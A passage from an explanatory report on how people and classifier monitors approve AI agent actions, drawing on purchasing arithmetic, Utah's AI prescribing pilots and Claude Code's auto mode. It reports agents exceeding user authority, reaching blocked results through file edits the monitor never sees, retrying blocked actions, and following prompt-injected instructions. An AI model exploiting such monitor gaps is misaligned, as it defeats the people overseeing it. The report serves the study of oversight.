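Nobody knows *p* and *L* for a particular order, so companies use signs that software can detect. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026) advises purchasing departments to keep human approval for choosing suppliers, contractual commitments and significant purchases. These mostly indicate a large *L*, while low confidence and novelty are meant to indicate a high *p*.

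| Trigger | A harmful action it misses | A harmless action it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | One of forty wrong orders for $2,900, just under a $3,000 threshold | The $20,000 order that a regular supplier gets every Monday |
| Irreversibility | An order that anyone could cancel within 24 hours, but that nobody looks at for three days | A thank-you email, which nobody can unsend |
| Low confidence | An order based on a wrong stock count that the executor has no reason to doubt | A correct order from an invoice in an unfamiliar layout |
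| Novelty | A mistyped count of 12 cases, which looks like many earlier counts | The first order from a good new supplier |

An approval threshold based only on amount doesn't account for the chance of error. If the $20,000 Monday order is wrong once in 10,000 times, an error loses the full amount, and reviewers catch half of the errors, each review is worth $1. At the same catch rate, reviewing a $400 order with a 10% chance of a total loss is worth $20, but that order falls below the threshold.

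Requiring approval for unusual purchases works poorly when most purchases are unusual. Romano notes that small, scattered purchases often include one-off items, duplicate supplier records and missing category codes, which leave software with few patterns to learn from. This rule would send a large share of them to a person. It can also miss an error that has lasted long enough to become part of the normal pattern. For example, after two months of doubled orders, it might flag the first correct one as unusual.

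Utah has published some of the few figures on how well triggers work in practice. Since January 2026 the state has been testing Doctronic's software for renewing existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months, when physicians reviewed every case. The software escalated 28% of cases, for reasons such as a need for new lab work, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious. It recommended renewal in the other 72%. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information before deciding on the rest.

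In 1,000 cases, that comes to about 193 justified escalations, 87 unnecessary ones and 65 cases where the software should perhaps have escalated but didn't. The triggers therefore identified about three quarters of the cases in which a physician wanted to be involved. Some of the 65 renewals may have been safe, since a physician can ask for a lab result without having found an error, but nobody would have known about them without universal review.

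### Chow's rule

A low-confidence trigger needs a threshold, and Chow (1957) offers a mathematical way to set it. The paper, which studies machines that read printed characters, assigns penalties to a wrong reading, a correct reading and a "rejection", in which the machine declines to name the character. Rejection here corresponds to escalation, not to a reviewer turning down an order.

Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, a correct one carries no penalty, and a rejection carries a penalty of *k*. If the machine's best answer has probability *q* of being right, the average penalty for acting on it is 1 − *q*. The machine should therefore act when *q* > 1 − *k* and reject the case otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses *k* = 0.2 as an example, which gives a threshold of 80%.

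This is the review rule with a perfect reviewer, where *p* is 1 − *q* and *k* is *r*/*L*. For a reviewer who catches only a share *c* of errors, the executor should act alone when

*q* > 1 − *r*/(*cL*)

With the figures above, the threshold is 98.5% when a wrong order costs $400 and 99.7% when it costs $2,000, so a single threshold for every order, such as 90%, would be hard to justify.

As the threshold rises, a person must review more cases to prevent each additional error. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow's later paper, derives the general relation between errors and rejections. If the scores are accurate, the system is wrong on one in five cases at an 80% threshold, so sending 100 more of these cases to a perfect reviewer prevents about 20 errors. At a 99% threshold, sending 100 more prevents about one.

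Later work disagrees somewhat about how accurate the scores must be. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The 2020 paper points out that the machine only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. This reasonably answers the objection for small errors near the top of the scale. For larger errors, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each category. A wholesaler could set a stricter threshold for fresh fruit if its executor tends to be overconfident about it.

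No confidence threshold helps much if wrong answers get the highest scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders are wrong and the executor is 99.9% confident in 40 of them. Even a 99.7% threshold sends at most ten of the wrong orders to the buyer. This can easily happen when the fault is in the data. An executor given a figure of 12 cases instead of 120 can do the arithmetic correctly and give the wrong order a high confidence score.

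In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model then estimated the chance that its finished solutions worked.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

In this ordinary kind of review, 72% of failed solutions got an estimate of 70% or higher. A company that escalated only solutions with estimates below 70% would have let those failures through.

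Scaling the estimates down corrects their average but doesn't help choose which cases a person must approve. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling made GPT's estimates match its success rate almost exactly. However, rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, and that order was barely informative. Given one successful and one failed solution, GPT gave the successful one the higher estimate 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini.

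Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced the share of failures that received high estimates from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost. For GPT, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. For the other two, it may also have improved the ordering of the estimates, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure. Newer models have since replaced all three. Also, an executor that is right 99% of the time on routine orders has less room to be overconfident.

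Training can make confidence scores more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small, older model to predict at each step whether it would complete its task. Before training, its scores on recorded attempts at a simulated shopping task were slightly worse than guessing. After training, they ranked a step from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 85% of the time. In two other simulated environments the figures were 68% and 72%, but a simple formula using only the step number and output length did at least as well.

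Hathidara also separated two abilities that a single accuracy figure combines. In live tests, the trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A purchasing executor that relied on such a score might be good at sending unfamiliar kinds of order to a buyer but poor at finding the occasional mistake in a familiar kind.

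Users also run into overconfidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, counted 237 complaints about agents that expressed too much certainty. The actual number of cases is presumably higher, because a user who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to complain.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

At three minutes each, one buyer can review 20 orders an hour. Even 19 an hour can still create a backlog, because requests arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and a reviewer completes an average of *μ* an hour while busy. If review times also vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is *λ*/(*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)) hours.

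| Requests per hour | Share of time the buyer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 22 | 100% | Keeps growing, by about 2 requests an hour |

Increasing the rate from 16 to 19 requests an hour adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the average wait almost five times as long. At 22 requests an hour, the buyer ends an eight-hour day with about 16 orders still waiting.

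In reality the buyer would probably start to hurry, which would lower the catch rate. Suppose a buyer reviews 12 new-supplier orders an hour, each worth $50 to review, for a total of $600. The company then adds ten routine reorders an hour, and the catch rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Each new-supplier review is now worth $40 and each routine one $0.80, so the total falls to $488 even though the buyer does nearly twice as many reviews.

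On 24 November 2026, Utah published a draft bill on AI in medicine that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of each output before it reaches the patient. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the definition excludes reviews by clinicians who are overloaded, rushed or missing the facts they need to judge a case. To apply this test, an inspector would need to know the length of the queue and the time spent on each case, as well as the number of approvals.

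When reviewers are scarce, a company should rank actions by *p* × *c* × *L* and review from the top until time runs out. A buyer who reviews 16 orders an hour can review 128 in an eight-hour day. A related method in computer science is bounded abstention, which *Abstaining Classification* describes as minimising the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide below a set value. The confidence threshold then depends on staffing as well as risk.

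A fixed quota is dangerous when a fault affects many orders at once. If a broken data feed makes 900 orders look strange on the same morning, the buyer sees only the worst 128 and the executor sends the rest without approval. A sudden jump in escalations should therefore stop the executor, because it is a better sign of a general fault than any single order.

### Batches and whole plans

Batch approval lets a reviewer accept many actions at once. If a buyer spends ten minutes on a screen of 50 routine reorders, each review costs 20 cents instead of $3. With *p* = 0.5% and *L* = $400, the review pays for itself if the buyer catches one in ten of the bad orders. A list can also make some errors easier to see. An order for 328 cases of tomatoes stands out if the other 49 orders are for 200 or fewer, or if the screen shows last week's quantity beside it.

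A button that approves a whole batch of orders at once can let bad orders through. If each order has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a batch of 50 contains at least one bad order 22% of the time, and at 5% this rises to 92%. The buyer needs to be able to remove a single order, because someone who can only accept or refuse the whole batch will be reluctant to hold up 49 good orders over one doubtful one. High-value orders are better approved separately, because in a batch they would get the same 12 seconds as every other order.

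A similar question for tasks with several steps is whether a person should approve each step or the whole plan. Suppose a wholesaler's agent has to find a new jam supplier. It searches for companies, requests quotes, picks a supplier, opens an account and places an order. Approving each step requires five reviews, and a buyer who sees only "open an account" can't tell whether the wholesaler needed a new supplier. Approving the plan at the start takes one review and lets the buyer question its purpose, but the plan doesn't yet include a price or a supplier's name.

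A sensible compromise is for the buyer to approve the plan with limits, such as a $2,000 maximum and a list of permitted suppliers, and to approve the final order separately. Software can check each step against the approved plan and require new approval if the agent departs from it. Without that check, the agent can do something other than what the buyer approved.

Some evidence suggests that seeing the finished work can make a reviewer too trusting, at least when the reviewer is a model. Kaddour and colleagues had the same models estimate the chance of success before any attempt, with less information. For all three models, these early estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than the later ones, although the differences could be due to chance. In one task, a model initially gave a 45% chance because it might not find the right setting in the browser's code. It raised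 its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed.

### When nobody answers

Every approval gate needs a rule for requests that get no answer. Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch depends on this rule, because an order that goes out after an hour without an answer never needed approval. Utah's draft bill makes the same distinction. Nonalgorithmic reports that, under the bill, review doesn't count as meaningful if the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.

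Holding the action until someone reviews it is usually the better default, but the same arithmetic applies. If the new-supplier order goes out without review, the expected loss is 5% of $2,000, or $100. If waiting until tomorrow costs $40 in lost sales, the executor should wait, but if it costs $300, it should send the order. The company should make this choice in advance for each kind of action. Otherwise the choice falls to whoever set the software's timeout, probably without considering tomato orders.

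Before falling back on the default, the software can send the request to a second reviewer. A request also shouldn't stay open forever. If the executor proposes an order on Friday and a buyer approves it on Monday, the executor should recalculate the quantity before placing the order, because the weekend's sales and deliveries have changed the stock count.

The log should record unanswered requests separately. If the software counts a timeout as an acceptance, the approval rate rises when the reviewer is away.

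### Utah's acne prescriptions

A new executor has no record, so its owner has to guess *p*. Starting with full review and loosening it later lets the owner measure *p* before relying on it. Amazon also removed its managers' overrides gradually, but the published accounts don't describe a test that the software had to pass at each step, whereas Utah has published one.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software prescribes acne creams and gels to adults in Utah. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health, and the software scores the acne and picks a treatment from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

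Accounts of the later stages differ. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the final checks are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), like Bruce, reports weekly samples, but it describes a second stage with its own 500 patients and daily reviews. The interval affects safety because a fault that starts just after a monthly check can continue about four times as long as one that starts just after a weekly check.

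According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla must meet two conditions besides the number of patients before it can advance. Its software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops", which are cases where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and the software should have escalated immediately. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. Nolla must also report any harm to a patient within 24 hours.

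The two conditions make sense under the review rule. The creams' likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so *L* is small for most mistakes, while a physician's time is expensive. *L* could be much larger for a patient who should never get the drug. The state therefore tolerates some disagreement about which cream to use but no missed exclusions.

The 95% test is weaker than it looks. If the state applies it to 100 cases, software with a long-run agreement rate of only 93% would still pass nearly 30% of the time. Physicians who see the software's choice first may also go along with it, so the agreement rate partly measures their willingness to approve. The American College of Physicians made a related objection to Utah's earlier pilot, writing that agreement rates alone don't show that software is safe for independent use. A stricter test would have physicians choose a treatment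 before seeing the software's choice.

Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. Fadul still called the first 100 patients "really critically important". Live patients may take worse photographs or answer the health questions carelessly, so the software may do worse with them than it did on the earlier cases.

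### What 100 cases without an error can prove

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for a trial with no errors is known as the rule of three. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher error rate, the chance of seeing at least one error would have been more than 95%.

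If a system makes no serious errors in 100 cases, we can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3%. If it makes none in 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%, which would still allow up to 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. Doctronic's pilot has longer stages, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. No serious errors among the first 250 would put the limit at 1.2%.

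The calculation assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only half, the limit doubles, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. The count also needs to include errors that a physician corrected before the prescription went out, because the software would have made them if it had acted alone. One serious error in 100 cases raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

Missed hard stops are harder to rule out, because only patients with an exclusion can reveal them. If ten of the first 100 patients have an exclusion and the software escalates all ten, the miss rate is based on only those ten cases and could still be as high as 26%. Nolla could get better evidence by adding test cases with known exclusions, which would take little effort and put no patient at risk.

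Sampling in the final stage can find common faults but not rare ones. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, 1% of them are wrong, and physicians check a random 10%. The sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten wrong prescriptions, and patients will already have received all ten. This is tolerable when the drug treats dry skin, but much less so when it could harm a pregnancy.

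### New models and new patients

The rule of three applies to one system and one kind of patient. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the clean record would apply only to the old model. A new model that was better on average could still make a new kind of mistake, such as misreading a health answer that the old model handled well. The company could run the new model on the 500 old cases first, but that would test it only on situations that have already come up.

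TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly with less scrutiny once a health system adopts it. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla requires written approval, signed by all parties, for changes to the company's proposal and safety protocol. This protects against an unannounced model update only if the protocol specifies the model version. Utah's draft bill would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run, so a reviewer could at least see when to restart the count of cases.

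The patient population can change even if the software doesn't. The first 500 people to sign up for an acne app may be younger and healthier than the next 5,000. If only 30 of them are over 50, a record with no errors puts the upper bound on the error rate for that group at about 10%, not 0.6%. Cases may also not be independent. If 400 of the 500 patients are nearly identical, those 400 cases provide little more evidence than one.

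A change of either kind, or a serious error, is a reason to go back to approving every prescription for a while. Fadul told KSL that the service might one day treat patients as young as 13. The pilot covers only adults, so the count would start at zero for teenagers.

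## How well people and models catch bad actions

In the earlier examples, the buyer is assumed to catch half of all bad orders. In a large experiment, people who approved an AI system's actions caught far fewer than half of the bad ones.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier built on a language model reviews the agent's actions, and the user sees few permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment that compared human review with classifier review.

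A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

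The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who reviews the commands a classifier allows may catch few of the bad ones it missed. These testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. At their average rate they would have rejected about 16, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

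The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain only part of the drop, since people who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point.

The catch rate in real work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Sampling error is only about two percentage points either way with this many testers, but the test setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, so developers might be more careful with their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take extra care, and real mistakes are rarely as obvious as these commands, so the rate could also be lower.

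Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its account of the experiment leaves out how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it missed 11% of the harmful commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

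Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task. The figures also leave out how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

### What approval rates can and can't prove

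Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The experiment supports that suspicion, but the approval rate alone doesn't, because it would also be high if users read the prompts carefully and found few bad requests.

Anthropic's classifier approves actions at an even higher rate than users do. In an earlier test it allowed 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

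The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. About 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command. If people reject plans for similar reasons, many of the rejections reflect disagreement about how to do the work.

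Reviewers' own accounts are better evidence of carelessness. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

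Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a problem because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

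Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about a problem presumably doesn't make people less careful, but it evidently isn't enough to make them review actions closely.

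### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.

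Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the increase in interruptions may simply be because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting a request, and so has less need to interrupt it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since people who distrust an agent are less likely to become experienced users of it.

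Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes 32% of them to users wanting to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch, which works if the person notices the problem in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder can finish almost at once. Interruption is therefore more useful when an agent spends half an hour heading in the wrong direction than when it is about to run a single destructive command. The interruption rate is as ambiguous as the approval rate, because nobody knows how many uninterrupted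 turns needed stopping.

### Why reviewers miss bad actions

The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands testers caught suggests that repetition wears reviewers down. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed 83% even at the start. Frequent requests also annoy people and lead them to turn off approvals. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that there is no point in using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

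Bad requests are also rare, so reviewers have little reason to expect one. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a person who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and seldom learns of a mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which half the requests were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people caught 45% of them, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study, where each tester saw a single planted command. Rarity could explain much of that gap, but the participants, tasks and commands differed too. Hossain and colleagues call for experiments that vary how often bad requests occur, which would show how much rarity matters.

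Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect an alert reviewer. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Software meant to help reviewers can have a similar effect. Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier study of a display that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

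Sometimes even a careful reviewer can't spot the problem because the approval prompt leaves out the relevant facts. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name looks normal. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

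To test what a prompt should contain, they assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of it, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
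| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests, and giving them more information cut that to 32.5%. Arranging the information around the consequence seemed to reduce it further, to nearly a quarter, but with 20 people per version that last improvement could be chance.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of real accidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

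The evidence on time pressure is thinner. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study said time pressure affected how closely they checked an agent. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who took longer made fewer unsafe approvals, but they also had more to read, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement. A proper test would give people different deadlines for the same requests, which neither study did.

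### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The American health insurer Cigna has a review system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") that compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. It automatically approves claims with the right diagnosis codes. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors used the system to reject other claims without examining them individually.

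According to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, which summarises an earlier report, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. The system didn't require doctors to open the patient's file.

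Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process for speeding up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna also argued that PxDx doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). In its court answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the court had already dismissed some of their claims.

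The company's reply about timing is reasonable, but a patient who has already had the treatment can still get an unexpected bill. The reply also doesn't address whether a doctor considered each case. If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors could hardly have done more than confirm the software's result.

None of this shows how many denials were wrong. But a doctor's approval is valuable mainly for catching cases where mismatched codes aren't a valid reason to refuse payment, such as when a clerk made a coding error or there was an unusual medical reason for the test. Evidence of these exceptions would be in the file.

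The doctors seem to have worked in a system that made checking optional and bulk approval easy, so automation bias may not be the main problem here either. A wrong denial costs the patient money and saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals. A company that counted only its own losses when applying the review-cost rule would therefore have little reason to pay for closer review.

### How a second model reviews an agent

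In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, a classifier model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions skip this review. The agent can freely read and search files, and run anything that the user's own narrow rules permit. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those changes later through version control. The classifier reviews other actions, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

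The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions that the agent has taken or proposed. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages that the agent has read, which could contain hidden instructions. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel job 123, a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

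The classifier's default rules cover over 20 kinds of action. It should block commands that destroy data or send it outside the company, weaken security, run code from untrusted sources, or skip a required review. It also takes into account what the user authorised. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a software project. If the agent tries to delete a batch of shared branches, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

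Each review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. The model reasons through the case and makes a final decision only if this check flags the action. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. If nobody is available, as when a program runs the agent overnight, the process ends.

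These retries also give a bad action several chances to get through. If the classifier independently missed 17% of attempts, an agent that tried three versions of the same bad action would get at least one through 43% of the time. The block message includes an instruction not to look for a way around the decision, but the agent may not follow it, as with any prompt.

Anthropic has since extended auto mode, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists as the default on every plan for new sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Gomes and McPeak introduce a comparable feature for the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, on the grounds that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

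### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage therefore reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

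The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, compared with 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff for the 0.4%. That is about nine misses, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

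An independent test in April gave a much worse result, with auto mode missing 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in managing software systems, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing away leftover files. In each task, the user's goal was clear, but the exact targets, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not.

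Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, reports that 142 of 253 actions that changed something were unauthorised, and that auto mode missed 115 of those 142. Combining these counts with the rates in the paper shows that the classifier never saw 51 of the unauthorised actions, because they were file edits inside the project folder. It saw and allowed another 64, and blocked the remaining 27.

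When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. A rule that sends commands but not edits to the classifier misses this. Knight Capital's checks had a similar gap because they came before the component that multiplied its orders. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) reports that permitted file operations in the working folder still skip the classifier.

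Even among the unauthorised actions it checked, the classifier blocked only 30%. It also blocked 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was no sign that an action was unauthorised.

| Bad actions | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions by an agent | 52 | 17% |
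| Unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks, seen by the classifier | 91 | 70% |
| All unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the difference to the choice of cases. They built their tasks so that permitted and forbidden targets were close together. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any mistakes that nobody noticed. Those mistakes are probably harder for a classifier to catch too.

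The labels in the ambiguous tasks are also open to some dispute. Another Claude model judged which actions were authorised, and people checked its work, but people can reasonably disagree about what a vague request permits. Vague requests are common in ordinary work, though, so the 81% is still relevant outside the lab. A company should expect a miss rate close to those at the top of the table for obvious dangers, and closer to those at the bottom for actions that are wrong only in context.

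Auto mode may do better on such tasks now. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing.

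Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its models with the permission checks off, so the models provided nearly all the protection. Willison worries about a subtler attack, in which the instructions for running a project's tests tell the agent to install a malicious package. Both the command and the reason for running it would look routine to any reviewer.

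In purchasing, too, a classifier would have no more basis than the buyer for blocking the order for 328 cases of tomatoes, unless it could compare the stock record with an independent count. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. It wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

### What raises the catch rate

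The evidence is mixed for the most obvious remedy, sending reviewers fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

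| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
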